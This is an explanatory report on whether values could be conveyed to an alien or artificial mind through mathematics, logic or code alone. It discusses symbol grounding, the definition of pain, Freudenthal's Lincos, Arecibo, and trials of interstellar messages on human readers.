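# Can values be specified to an alien mind through formal languages alone?

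## The question and its parts

A value specification states which outcomes or conduct to prefer, precisely enough for another mind to apply it. The question is whether anyone could write one using only mathematics, logic or computer code, for a reader who shares none of the writer's language, body or culture. A civilization on another planet that picked up a radio signal would be such a reader, and an artificial intelligence with an unfamiliar design might be another. Designers of interstellar messages have worked on related problems since the mid-twentieth century, mostly using arithmetic and astronomy. Philosophers came to parts of the question by asking how symbols get their meaning, and AI researchers came to it because they needed to give machines goals.

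In this report, an alien mind is any mind, extraterrestrial or artificial, that may not share the sender's concepts, senses or motives. The sender composes the message, and the receiver has to make sense of it.

### Symbols and what they stand for

A formal language is a system of symbols with exact rules for forming and transforming expressions. Predicate logic is one. So is any programming language, and so is Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A toy example takes three lines:

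1. An expression has the form x + y = z, where x, y and z are rows of one or more strokes.
2. `| + | = ||` is a theorem.
3. Given any theorem, adding one stroke to x or to y, and one stroke to z, yields another theorem.

Three applications of the last rule lead from `| + | = ||` to `|| + ||| = |||||`. The string `|| + | = ||` has the right form, but the rules never produce it, and `+ | = =` does not have the right form. All of this is syntax, the part of a language that concerns which strings the rules permit, and a machine with no notion of number could check it.

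Semantics concerns what the strings stand for. A human reader will see addition, reading each row of strokes as a number of things. But the rules fit the lengths of rods placed end to end, or the durations of consecutive sounds, just as well, and someone with only the three lines could not tell which the writer meant.

Reference is the relation between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. People often establish it by ostension, which means presenting an instance, as when a parent points at a dog and says "dog". A sender who cannot point needs an anchor, something outside the symbols that both sides can observe, such as a pulse in the signal, the length of a silence, or a spectral line (a fixed wavelength at which a given kind of atom emits or absorbs light). Grounding is the broader term for any connection of symbols to perception, action or the world, as opposed to their connections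 with one another.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts his comparison to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, in which a reader could follow entries to other entries forever without finding out what any of them is about. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends the point to first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, so making a language exact does not by itself solve the problem. Harnad thought the problem could be solved, though. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he aimed it only at AI systems that work by manipulating symbols, and he suggested combining them with neural networks. He thought meaning needed two kinds of representation that are not symbols: analogs of how things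 look, sound or feel, and representations of the features shared across a category. A formal message can at most describe these, and the receiver would have to connect the description to senses of its own.

### What "alone" rules out

A sender limited to formal languages cannot use most of the ways people pass on values. The sender and receiver share no natural language, so the symbols come with no explanation in English or Chinese. The sender has no pictures, which in any case require a viewer with something like eyes and a convention for reading a flat pattern as a solid object. The two share no surroundings, so the sender cannot point at anything nearby. They also cannot converse, so the receiver cannot ask what a symbol means, and the sender cannot notice and correct a misunderstanding. Finally, the sender does not train the receiver by showing it a great many examples or rewarding it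 for the right responses. A child learning the word "hurt" depends on surroundings, conversation and correction from the start.

The sender still has a little more than bare symbols, because a message must arrive as something physical, and the receiver can measure the number, order and duration of its pulses. Hydrogen also has the same spectral lines everywhere, as far as astronomers can tell. The British scientist Lancelot Hogben relied on this sort of common ground in 1952, when he sketched a system of radio signals called Astraglossa. *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part I* (De Piccoli, 2026) relates that Hogben wanted number to be the first common idiom and astronomy the first factual topic. Excluding these shared physical facts as a kind of shared surroundings would make the answer no almost by definition, at least for any value that concerns the physical world. It is more interesting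 to let the sender use whatever physics offers to everyone and ask how far toward values that reaches.

### Four tasks for a message about values

Take the instruction "relieve pain". It is short, and few people would object to it, so whatever goes wrong in sending it is unlikely to be a quarrel about ethics. A sender might write it in logic like this:

∀b ∀t ( Pain(b, t) → O ¬Pain(b, t+1) )

For every being b and every time t, if b is in pain at t, then it ought to be the case (written O) that b is not in pain at the next moment. Four conditions must hold for a receiver to act on this formula as the sender meant.

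**Parsing.** The receiver has to recognize the signal as a message, find where one symbol stops and the next begins, and work out the rules, such as that Pain takes two arguments and that O attaches to a whole statement. Formal languages suit this task because their rules are few and have no exceptions. But a receiver could parse the line without knowing what it is about, because replacing Pain with Hunger or Flight would leave the structure unchanged.

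**Reference.** The symbol b has to attach to beings, t to time, and Pain to pain. Time has anchors, but pain is much harder, and even specialists who share a species and a profession have struggled to define it. The International Association for the Study of Pain took two years to revise the definition it had used since 1979. *Don't tell me, show me* (Jordan, Martens and Birnie, 2021) describes the 2020 revision, which defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or one resembling such an experience. The association's notes add that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain, and that individuals learn the concept through their life experiences, which an alien receiver would not have had.

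A sender could try to explain pain through chemistry, which an alien might well know, rather than through experience. IUPAC's *pain* (2015), a chemistry glossary entry, partly does this by describing nerve conduction from a site of injury to the brain and listing chemicals that take part, including histamine. Yet it opens with "conscious awareness of an unpleasant sensation", so it still relies on the experience that the sender most needed to explain. *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain* (Cohen, Quintner and van Rysewyk, 2018) proposed defining pain as a "mutually recognizable somatic experience" that reflects a person's apprehension of a threat to their integrity. That definition works between people because they have similar bodies, but an alien may not have a body like ours.

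Outward behavior is no safer a guide to pain. Jordan and her coauthors recall the case of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who died in 1985. Surgeons had operated on his heart while he was conscious, giving him drugs that kept him from moving but no anesthetic. A receiver that identified pain with crying and flinching would have concluded that he felt none. A receiver that identified pain with tissue damage could have recognized his pain but missed Isabel Jordan's. As a teenager she had severe pain for which doctors could find no physical source, and she writes that the longer she went without a diagnosis, the less support she received. She credits the word "resembling" in the new definition with making room for cases like hers.

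**Expression.** Even if Pain does refer to pain, the line may fail to express the value. Killing b or making b permanently unconscious would satisfy it. It also requires ending the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a stove, although pain usually serves an adaptive role, according to the pain association's notes. It doesn't settle what to do when relieving one being's pain causes another's. The O also needs explaining to a receiver that may so far have seen only statements about what is the case.

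**Adoption** means that a receiver comes to act on a value, which is different from understanding it. A torturer understands pain very well and still inflicts it. Jordan and colleagues point out that medicine has had a shared definition of pain since 1979, yet more than forty years later children still suffer pain that clinicians could have prevented or treated. They take this as a sign that many clinicians do not understand the definition, so it is not a clear example of understanding without adoption. Still, these clinicians had bodies like their patients' and a professional duty to help, and a sender can't assume that an alien has either.

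### Earlier attempts at an exact universal language

The hope that an exact language could carry any thought to any reader is much older than radio. In a letter of 1629, Descartes judged that a universal language was possible in principle if one listed the simple concepts, put them in order, and gave each a sign. He thought it unrealizable in practice because it required the true philosophy first, as Couturat explains in *The Logic of Leibniz* (1901, translated 2012). Two Britons later tried to build such a language. George Dalgarno sorted all concepts into seventeen classes in 1661, and John Wilkins used forty in 1668. In *An essay towards a real character, and a philosophical language*, Wilkins held that a "just enumeration" of all things and notions had to come first.

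Wilkins's word for "cat" shows how the scheme worked. Zi is the class of beasts. The fourth consonant in his list, p, marks the fourth group, the rapacious beasts of the cat kind, and the fourth vowel, i, marks the fourth species in that group, which gives Zipi. De Piccoli notes that one wrong letter gives Ziti, a jackal. The word is meant to contain its own definition, but it only gives a position in Wilkins's tables, which are in English. Someone without the tables learns only that a Zipi is the fourth item in the fourth group of something. The tables, which group bears with cats and armadillos with dogs, also reflect what an educated Englishman of the time believed about the world.

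Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz admired Wilkins's work but wanted a set of signs to reason with, and he considered arithmetic and algebra the first samples of it. Once the language existed, two philosophers who disagreed could pick up their pens and say "let us calculate". He expected it to cover values as well. In a 1677 letter that Couturat quotes, he wrote that with such signs people could "reason in metaphysics and in ethics more or less as in geometry and analysis". His proposal was for people who already had the concepts and kept making mistakes with them. Calculation can show that a conclusion about pain follows from certain premises, but a newcomer does not learn from it what pain is, and it does not supply the first premise that pain is bad.

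Mathematical logic carried out much of the plan, though historians disagree about how much its founders owed to Leibniz, whose most important logical papers came out only in the early twentieth century. George Boole turned logic into a kind of algebra. Gottlob Frege published a logical notation in 1879 and insisted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Influence on 19th Century Logic*, that its purpose was to express contents precisely and not merely to calculate. In 1889 Giuseppe Peano set out the axioms of arithmetic in symbols, and he believed the same notation could express the propositions of any science if one added symbols for that science's entities. Peano thus left open the vocabulary that Wilkins had tried to fix in advance, and somebody still had to explain each new symbol to the reader. Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician who built on Peano's work, set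 out to explain such symbols to extraterrestrial readers in his language Lincos, published in 1960.

### Machines as receivers

The question arises for AI because a programmer who wants a machine to pursue a goal may have to write that goal in code. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, uses the example of happiness, which no programming language has as a primitive. Defining it through other human concepts leaves those concepts to be defined, so the definition has to end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, adds that a machine will act as programmed, and that its program may poorly match what its makers intended.

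Ernest Davis thought Bostrom had exaggerated. *Superintelligence 20*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, quotes Davis comparing the argument to the 1960s complaint that a machine could never be intelligent if all it can do is manipulate registers. The comparison is fair, since programs now do many things that nobody knows how to define in terms of registers. But they mostly learned to do them from data, and the word "alone" in the question excludes training. Davis's objection is therefore a better reason for optimism about AI than about formal definitions.

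Today's language models are very different from an alien that knows nothing about humans. They learn from enormous quantities of human text, in which people complain of pain, describe it and try to treat it, and their developers state the values they want mostly in natural language. This may or may not ground a model's use of the word "pain". *An Essay concerning machine understanding* holds that patterns of word use can reveal that two words have similar meanings without revealing what those meanings are. Even so, the models start with a vast record of human life that an alien receiving an interstellar message would lack. A chatbot's sensible answer to a question about pain is therefore weak evidence about what logic or mathematics could convey without that record.

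## How a message teaches arithmetic, logic and physics

A sender who cannot rely on a record of human life has to begin with something the receiver already knows, and Hans Freudenthal chose counting. His book *Lincos* (1960), short for *lingua cosmica*, sets out a course of radio broadcasts that starts with single pulses and reaches the masses and orbits of the planets some two hundred pages later. Its four chapters cover mathematics; time; behavior; and space, motion and mass. Freudenthal announced a second volume, but it never came out.

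Freudenthal thought the receiver's job would be easier than a codebreaker's, because a cipher is meant to keep strangers out and he would make his message as clear as he could. David Kahn, a historian of codes, called such a design "anticryptography", a word Coyne (2021) quotes in *cryptography for space aliens*. Freudenthal assumed that his readers would resemble humans in their mental faculties, though not necessarily in their bodies, and that they would already know mathematics, which some philosophers doubt. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part II* (2026) describes Lincos as the reverse of schoolteaching, because it uses shared mathematics to teach a language, while a schoolteacher uses a shared language to teach mathematics.

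### Pulses, comparisons and variables

Lincos words consist of radio signals of different lengths and wavelengths. Freudenthal left the sound of most of them open and wrote familiar symbols in their place, so the `>` below stands for some noise that means nothing to the receiver yet. Numbers are an exception. The word for five is five short pulses, which makes it an instance of what it names, and so a form of ostension. Pauses serve as punctuation, with longer pauses for bigger divisions, and Freudenthal expected receivers to understand that without help. The first sentences look like this, as Bassi reproduces them in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, a 1992 survey of the language:

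```
· · · · ·  >  · · ·
· · ·  <  · · · · ·
· · · ·  =  · · · ·
· · · ·  +  · ·  =  · · · · · ·
```

Each line stands for a long series of the same type. A receiver who counts the pulses will notice that the first noise always follows the larger number and the second always follows the smaller.

The order of the lessons matters, and Freudenthal (1980), in *Towards a Cosmic Language*, shows why with an opening that fails. Suppose the sender begins with these two sentences, using pulses where the numerals are:

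```
4 POF 2 RIK 6
2 POF 1 RIK 3
```

POF seems to mean "plus" and RIK "equals", but POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", so that the first line reads "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". More sums would not help, because a + b = c is true exactly when a = c − b, so the second reading fits every sum that the first one fits. Freudenthal's remedy was to allow at most one word of uncertain meaning in a sentence. The sender first transmits sentences like `4 RIK 4`, and introduces POF only when the receiver has had a fair chance to understand RIK.

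With "equals" in place, the sender can introduce shorter numerals. One pulse equals 1, two pulses equal 10, three equal 11, and so on up to thirteen pulses, which equal 1101. The notation is binary because Freudenthal saw no reason to suppose that everyone has ten fingers. Variables come next, in a series like this one (in decimal notation, for convenience):

```
4 + 6  > 2 + 6
4 + 11 > 2 + 11
4 + 9  > 2 + 9
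4 + a  > 2 + a
```

Only one number changes from line to line, and then an unfamiliar noise replaces it. The receiver should conclude that the noise stands for any number.

The sender uses the algebra to teach logic, transmitting pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first, such as x + 2 = 7 and x = 5, with a new word between them that must mean "implies". The sender introduces "and" and "or" in a similar way. Repeating fractions are used to teach "and so on", as one third in binary is 0.010101 without end. Freudenthal considered this term the key to all of mathematics. The sender names a set, such as the prime numbers, only after showing several numbers that belong to it and several that don't, and introduces the word for "set" after naming a few sets. Bassi estimates that by the end of the chapter, the receiver has reached the level of a first-year logic student.

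### What a few examples settle

This course never defines a number. Peano's axioms would do so in a few lines, but Bassi notes that Freudenthal left them out deliberately. He relied on what he called quasi-general definitions, in which the sender gives some instances of a rule and expects the receiver to infer the rule. Latronico (2008), in *Communication Against Logical Form*, objects that a logician would not count this as a definition. Someone who has seen "=" only with the numbers 1 to 5 has no formal rule that allows them to write anything beginning with "6 =".

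The gap shows up in real proposals too. Brian McConnell, a communications engineer, wants to teach aliens a programming language, and his *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) introduces an unknown symbol with eight lines:

```
1 ? 1 = 2      1 ? 3 = 4
1 ? 2 = 3      3 ? 1 = 4
2 ? 1 = 3      4 ? 0 = 4
2 ? 2 = 4      0 ? 4 = 4
```

He writes that we can see right away that the symbol "?" means addition. But no number in the list exceeds 4, so the lines fit addition modulo 5 just as well, where counting returns to 0 after 4 and 3 ? 3 would be 1. Adding the line 3 ? 3 = 6 would rule out modulo 5 but not modulo 7, and however long the list gets, some larger modulus will still fit. This reading isn't far-fetched, because ordinary computer hardware adds this way, with a very large number in place of the 5.

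Philosophers have studied the problem in a more general form. Nelson Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is observed before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect an emerald first observed after that date to be green, not blue. In *Meaning and Rule-Following*, Sanson compares the two inferences, that all emeralds are green and that all are grue, and asks what makes one good and the other bad. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke introduced a counterpart for arithmetic called "quus", an operation that gives the same result as plus if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. As PhilPapers' *kripkenstein on meaning* explains, we can assume that a person's whole history of using "+" is compatible with quus.

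According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the argument Kripke drew from Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about a speaker's behavior, mind or social life determines what the speaker means. This is more radical than saying we lack evidence of what the speaker means. If the argument is right, it applies to two neighbors talking as much as to Freudenthal's aliens, so it can't be a special objection to Lincos. But the answer Kripke found in Wittgenstein does bear on the interstellar case. It says, roughly, that we call a person's use of "plus" correct when it agrees with the use of a community whose members can check one another. Sender and receiver do not form such a community, because nobody on Earth will know if the receiver gets 5 for 68 + 57. Reiland's *Rule-Following II* surveys more recent attempts to answer the argument.

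General laws rule out more interpretations than individual sums do. The Lincos sentence 4 + a > 2 + a fails in any arithmetic that wraps around. In arithmetic modulo 5, for example, setting a to 1 gives 0 > 3, which is false. A receiver who takes a to stand for every number can therefore rule out all the wraparound readings at once. But the receiver must again infer from a handful of examples that a stands for every number.

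In Latronico's view, the receiver has to close the gap by assuming that somebody composed the message to be understood, and by asking what the sender meant by choosing these examples. Freudenthal's first sentences depend heavily on this assumption because they are all true. Equal numbers of pulses on either side of "=" also fit the meaning "is no smaller than", and the only evidence against that reading is that a line like 5 = 3 never appears. Its absence is evidence if the receiver believes that a helpful sender would have included such a line if "=" meant that.

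The receiver has to make the same kind of guess about questions. In Lincos, `?x x = 1 + 10` means "Which x equals 1 + 10?", and the intended answer is x = 11. But x = 1 + 10 is also true, and the receiver has just learned that equal expressions can replace one another, so it could take that as an answer too. Freudenthal can't mark it wrong because he has not yet introduced words for approving or rejecting anything. He can only send good answers and hope the receiver sees what they have in common. Latronico points out that a computer would treat "11" and "1 + 10" as synonyms. A receiver has to realize that the questioner wants the result of a calculation, which doesn't follow from logic.

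These gaps in the logic are real, but they probably do little harm in arithmetic. A receiver that can already add only has to use the eight examples to choose among operations it knows, not construct a rule from them, and ordinary addition should be one of the first it considers. The examples label a concept the receiver already has. Teaching the word "pain" this way would require a receiver that already had a concept of pain, or something close to it.

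### Durations, events and units

Time is the subject of the second chapter, and here the signal itself can serve as the anchor. The sender transmits an unknown word, a long dash, "equals", a second unknown word and a number:

```
Dur ———————— = Sec 3
```

Dashes of other lengths follow, on other wavelengths. The number always grows in proportion to the length of the dash, whatever the wavelength, so the receiver can guess that the first word means duration and the second names a unit. If the two planets were moving apart at 100 kilometers per second, every dash would arrive about one part in three thousand too long. The proportions would stay the same, but the receiver's estimate of a second would be slightly off.

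The sender teaches "before" and "after" with pairs of dashes on different wavelengths. The sender also starts a clock, which ticks on its own wavelength for the rest of the course so that later sentences can give dates. To teach "happen", the sender transmits a complicated noise between two readings of the clock. The next sentence contains both readings, a new word for "happen" and a copy of the noise, and it means that the noise happened between those two times.

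In each of these lessons the sender points at a piece of the broadcast, because there is nothing else to point at. Latronico counts only two subjects that Freudenthal can present directly this way, numbers and time. All other words have to get their meaning from chains of sentences that lead back to those two. Freudenthal called words like the pulse numerals "ideophonetic" and insisted, as Shells and Pebbles quotes him, that their essential features "must not be changed". The sender could swap most of the other words around at will.

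The fourth chapter follows one of these chains to length and mass. By then Freudenthal has introduced imaginary speakers, and two speakers who perceive the same event at different times must be in different places. He makes the distance between them proportional to the delay of a message from one to the other. Since the receiver knows the second, telling it the speed of light in meters per second also tells it the length of a meter. The light that hydrogen emits allows a more precise version:

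1/λ = R (1/n² − 1/m²)

Here λ is the wavelength, n and m are whole numbers with m larger than n, and R is the Rydberg constant, about 10,973,732 per meter. A receiver that has measured R in its own units can divide one value by the other to get the ratio between the two units of length. A similar comparison using Newton's law of gravitation gives the unit of mass.

Michael Busch, a planetary scientist, later designed a message that starts from numbers without units. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes it. A proton has 1,836.15 times the mass of an electron in any unit, so a physicist anywhere might recognize the number. The message gives this ratio and a few others, including the fine-structure constant, about 1/137.036, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. Formulas then link these numbers to the Planck units, which physicists derive from constants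 such as the speed of light. With these units, Busch could define protons, neutrons and electrons by mass and charge, atoms by their particles, and molecules by their atoms.

Chemistry of this sort would cover a small part of "relieve pain". Histamine, which IUPAC's glossary lists in its entry on pain, has five carbon atoms, nine hydrogen and three nitrogen. Other molecules have the same formula, so the sender would also need a way to specify which atoms bond to which, but that seems feasible. The receiver could then synthesize histamine without knowing why the sender had described it.

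### Pictures and programs

The best-known interstellar message, sent in November 1974 from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, relies on pictures. It consists of 1,679 binary digits. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, the only rectangle the digits can fill, apart from a single line, is 23 by 73. Arranged the right way round, they show rows of binary numbers, a human figure and other images.

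In a chapter of Vakoch's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2014, published by NASA), Richard Saint-Gelais asks why the receiver would try a rectangle. Painting and drawing inside rectangles is a human habit, and a triangular or hexagonal frame is conceivable. He concludes more broadly that a sender can add instructions for reading a message, but the receiver has to interpret those too, along with any further instructions that explain them. At some point the receiver must make a guess that nothing in the signal guarantees.

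Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas combined symbols with pictures in the two Cosmic Call messages, which a transmitter in Crimea sent to nearby stars in 1999 and 2003. They started from Lincos, according to Science Focus' *Alien contact*, but drew their symbols as small bitmaps and arranged them on pages of basic mathematics, physics and astronomy. Busch and Reddick estimate that their own message, made only of symbols, uses two-fifths as many digits as the first twelve Cosmic Call pages to hold about the same amount of information.

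McConnell would rather send software. A programming language needs brackets, arithmetic, comparisons, a way to choose between actions based on a condition, memory it can read and write, and a way to define reusable functions. A message can teach each of these with its own set of examples, like the eight lines for addition, and any program can be broken down into a small set of such operations. Paul Fitzpatrick developed the idea in full at MIT. His system, CosmicOS, uses four symbols (0, 1 and two brackets) to build a language that can express any computation.

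A program has a large advantage over a text because the receiver can run it. McConnell's example is a simulation of the sender's planetary system. Fifty bytes can hold the position and velocity of one body, so a program that tracks a thousand bodies would fit into less than 100 kilobytes. A receiver with good telescopes could compare the simulated orbits with the real ones, and a match would be strong evidence that it had understood the symbols. This partly makes up for the lack of feedback in a one-way message, because a receiver that misread the symbol for multiplication would get nonsense and could try again.

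An alien could still run a program without understanding how it works or what it is for. McConnell warns that people might do the same with an alien program, and compares this with machine-learning systems whose builders cannot predict what they will do. Suppose the program assigned a number to every state of a simulated world, with lower numbers for states that contained more pain. An alien computer could produce the right number each time, but the alien could not tell from the numbers that the sender preferred the high ones.

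### Trials on human readers

A few designers have tried their messages out on people. In 1962 the astronomer Frank Drake tested an early version of what became the Arecibo message. Heller (2017), in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, recounts that Drake gave a string of binary digits to nine colleagues who had attended a conference on extraterrestrial intelligence with him. Only Bernard Oliver answered, with a string of his own that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass. Oliver had evidently worked out that Drake's digits made a picture, but we can't tell from his joke how much of it he had understood. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had found the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers sent Drake a successful decryption.

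The most informative trial is Busch and Reddick's, because its message contained no pictures. Busch wrote the message, which was about 75 kilobits long without repetitions, and Rachel Reddick, who was in Stanford's physics department, tried to read it. Her copy lacked 10 to 20 percent of the material from the beginning and about 2 percent of the rest, to imitate a telescope that tunes in late and sometimes drops out. Busch had repeated each part three times on average to make up for such losses. Reddick worked mostly with pencil and paper and a text editor's search-and-replace function.

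Reddick first noticed that two strings of digits were far more common than any others and occurred almost equally often. She concluded from the order in which they appeared side by side that they were closing and opening brackets. She identified "equals" from lines with the same string on either side of a third. Busch had also included lines for "not equal", so Reddick had contrasting cases from the start and did not have to rely on what the sender had left out. Integers, variables, arithmetic and the quadratic formula followed. The step from mathematics to physics was the hardest, but once she recognized the units, she found the rest easy to follow. After about twelve hours she had an accurate reading of the whole message, which ended with a description of the Sun, its planets and the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere.

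Mathematics also lets a reader detect some errors from the message itself. The published decoded text gives e, the base of natural logarithms, as 2.78183, when it actually begins 2.71828. The text correctly gives the square of e as 7.38906, so a reader could find the error by comparing the two numbers. An error in a statement of values would be much harder to find, unless the sender had stated many values that depended on one another.

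Still, this was one reader, and her education was very like the writer's. She already knew what the Sun is made of. She also recognized the formulas for hydrogen, oxygen and water, which got her through the chemistry faster than Busch had planned. Busch had also told her not to look for a picture with prime-numbered sides. Five undergraduates who spent up to an hour each on the same message got less far. Three found the brackets, and two of them also found "equals", "not equal" and the notation for integers.

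In April 2016 the astrophysicist René Heller posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook and asked people to imagine that they came from a star fifty light-years away. The number of digits is 7 × 359 × 757, so they can be arranged as seven pages of 359 by 757 dots. One page is a frame that shows the page size, one counts from 0 to 756 in binary, and one lists the first 757 prime numbers. The other four are pictures, each with a number for size and a number for time. Heller gave the sizes in a variant of the Planck length that differs from the usual one by a factor of about 2.5, because aliens were unlikely to have chosen exactly the human convention. Solvers could work out the unit from a picture of a wave labeled with the signal's wavelength, which they could also calculate from the frequency he had announced. In that unit, the alien pictured on the next page is 2.45 meters tall.

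Within about five weeks, Heller had received more than 300 replies and 66 correct solutions from 71 people, two of whom were still in high school. About half of the solutions were fully independent. The others had some help from public discussion, including a spoiler posted on Reddit on May 7. Few submissions before that day were correct, but most later ones were.

He had also made the task easier by asking six questions, such as how tall the aliens typically are and how long they live, which showed readers which quantities to look for. Heller admits that nobody has yet shown that readers would connect the numbers with the right quantities without the questions. Even with them, many readers took the time beside the wave to be its period, when he had meant the fifty years that the signal had been traveling.

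In 2023, the European Space Agency's Mars orbiter transmitted a cryptic signal to Earth for "A Sign in Space", a project by the artist Daniela de Paulis. ESA reports that some 5,000 volunteers gathered online and took ten days to extract an image of scattered white dots on black from the raw radio data. Nobody identified what the dots encoded until June 2024, when Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter in the United States, ran simulations for days and found five amino acids. It is still unclear what the sender meant by them, and de Paulis says that the solution doesn't interest her. Because the project is an artwork, it provides little evidence of how well a careful primer would work, but it does show that readers can correctly identify a message's contents without learning why it was sent.

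These four messages described numbers, atoms, bodies and planets, but none contained a value, or any statement that one thing was better than another. Busch and Reddick end by asking how much data a reader would need to decipher more complicated ideas, but their trial gives no basis for an estimate. All the readers were also human. Heller doubts that a truly blind test is possible on Earth, because modern communication has left no separate civilization with its own astronomy.

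### Scripts whose numbers came first

Dead scripts offer a rough substitute, since their writers could not help the people who later tried to read them. The anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley examine Maya writing for this purpose in Vakoch's collection. In the 1860s the Abbé Brasseur de Bourbourg found a manuscript by a sixteenth-century Spanish bishop that explained the Maya names for days and months. His work eventually led scholars to understand Maya numbers, which use a dot for one, a bar for five, a sign for zero and a base of twenty. Scholars then reconstructed how the Maya had tracked the Sun, the Moon and Venus.

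Most of the other signs remained unread for most of a century. In 1952 the Russian scholar Yuri Knorozov showed that they stood for syllables and other units of speech, and that knowledge of living Mayan languages could help in reading them. Finney and Bentley think the early success with numbers had hindered decipherment by encouraging the belief that each sign expressed an idea directly, with no connection to a spoken language. Some scholars expected the texts to be mainly about mathematics and astronomy. The carvings on an altar at Copán depict sixteen rulers of the city, but one theory held that they showed a congress of astronomers. Most of the inscriptions turned out to be about kings, dynasties and wars.

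Readers of other ancient scripts also needed a language they knew. Etruscan survives in more than 10,000 funerary inscriptions, in letters close enough to early Greek that scholars can pronounce them. But scholars have found no long parallel text and no well-known related language, and Etruscan, in a line Finney and Bentley quote, "can be read, but it has never been translated". Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Crete, in the 1950s without a parallel text. He sorted the signs by purely formal patterns, then found to his surprise that the language was Greek, which he could recognize.

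Readers of Linear A, an older Cretan script, could follow the arithmetic on its accounting tablets but could not work out from the sums what language the clerks spoke. A word that they transcribe as *ku-ro* often stands beside a number equal to the sum of the entries above it, so it probably means "total". A receiver would learn a word of Lincos in a very similar way.

When Finney presented the Maya case at a space conference in Jerusalem in 1994, audience members lectured him on prime numbers and physical constants. The astronomer Jean Heidmann told him that a civilization could simply transmit its encyclopedia, which intelligent receivers would understand with powerful algorithms. His critics had a point, because Maya scribes wrote for people who spoke their language, and a sender who writes for strangers can do far better, as Reddick's twelve hours suggest. Finney and Bentley granted that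 a receiver might recognize numbers and physical constants, but they doubted that this could lead to a discussion of biology, culture or history, and a sender's values belong with those subjects. Freudenthal had already tried to get that far in the third chapter of *Lincos*, in which his imaginary speakers judge one another's answers.

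## How interstellar languages try to express good and bad

Freudenthal wrote the third chapter of *Lincos* as a kind of radio play. He could not describe human beings abstractly to a receiver who had learned only some mathematics and a way of measuring time, so he showed them acting instead. The characters are voices with arbitrary names such as Ha and Hb. Lincos has no words yet for bodies or movement, so the characters can only talk, and only about mathematics. Freudenthal considered this the most difficult chapter he had written.

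He gave the speakers two words for judging one another, Ben for "good" and Mal for "bad". He needed both because "it is impossible to stage good actions only". If every act in the play met with approval, the receiver could not tell what the approval was for. The recordings aboard the two Voyager spacecraft have this defect. In *A Shadow of Ourselves*, Douglas Vakoch, who directed message composition at the SETI Institute, points out that their hundred-odd pictures include families and cooperation but no war, poverty or genocide. Vakoch wanted messages to admit such things for the sake of honesty, but including them would also help the receiver learn the words for good and bad.

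### Three answers to one equation

Numbers are nearly all the receiver has met so far, so the chapter begins by stating that Ha, Hb and the others are not numbers. It then presents classroom-style exchanges. The sentence `Ha Inq Hb ?x 2x = 5` means that Ha asks Hb which x makes 2x equal to 5. Hb answers 5/2, and Ha replies Ben. After many such exchanges, the receiver should guess that Inq means "says to" and that Ben expresses approval. Bassi compares the receiver to a theater spectator, who has to treat invented events as if they were happening.

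In the most instructive exchange, Ha asks for the x that makes 4x equal to 10, and Hb makes three attempts:

| Hb's answer | Is it true? | Is it in lowest terms? | Ha's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10/4 | yes | no | Mal |
| 1/4 | no | yes | Mal |
| 5/2 | yes | yes | Ben |

The answer 10/4 is true, because four times 10/4 is 10, and 1/4 is in lowest terms, but neither was called Ben. So Ben must mean something that requires an answer to be both true and in lowest terms, at least when the question is about fractions.

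Latronico describes a similar exchange in which Ha asks how much 100 + 1 is and Hb replies "100 + 1". Ha says that the reply is true but that the event of Hb saying it is bad. Lincos can draw this distinction because it uses clock times to identify events. Its word for "true" applies to the statement 100 + 1 = 100 + 1, while its word for "bad", Mal, applies to what happened between two clock times. A language of values needs a similar device because being in pain and relieving pain are also events, which are neither true nor false.

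### Other things Ben could mean

The three answers fit several meanings that Freudenthal did not intend. But the chapter goes on to teach enough words for a sender to build a dialogue against each of these:

| Possible meaning of Ben | Why the three answers fit it | A dialogue that would exclude it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "as expected" | Ha set the problem and may have had 5/2 in mind | Ha tells Hc that Hb will say 10/4; Hb says it, and Ha replies Mal |
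| "finished" | Hb tries again after each Mal and stops after Ben | Ha asks for the primes between 10 and 20; Hb says 11, Ha says Ben, and Hb goes on to 13 |
| "polite" | an unreduced fraction might be bad manners | Hb asks very politely whether he may answer, gives a false answer, and Ha replies Mal |
| "permitted" | a rule might forbid unreduced fractions | in a game, Ha makes a legal move that lets Hb win, and Hc calls the move Mal |
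| "pleasing to Ha" | Ha may simply like 5/2 | Ha, who wanted to win, loses a game and calls Hb's winning move Ben |

One of Freudenthal's own games can supply the dialogue about permission. Two players take turns adding a number from one to ten to a running total, and whoever passes 100 wins. Suppose the total is 85 and it is Ha's turn. If Ha adds 5, the total is 90, and he will win on his next turn whatever Hb does. If he adds 6, the total is 91, and Hb can add 10 and win at once. The rules allow Ha to add 6, so if Hc calls that move Mal, the word cannot mean "forbidden". But a dialogue that rules out one meaning can easily suggest another, and here Mal seems to mean "unwise". The move is also good for Hb, so the receiver has to ask whom a thing is good or bad for, a question that never came up with fractions.

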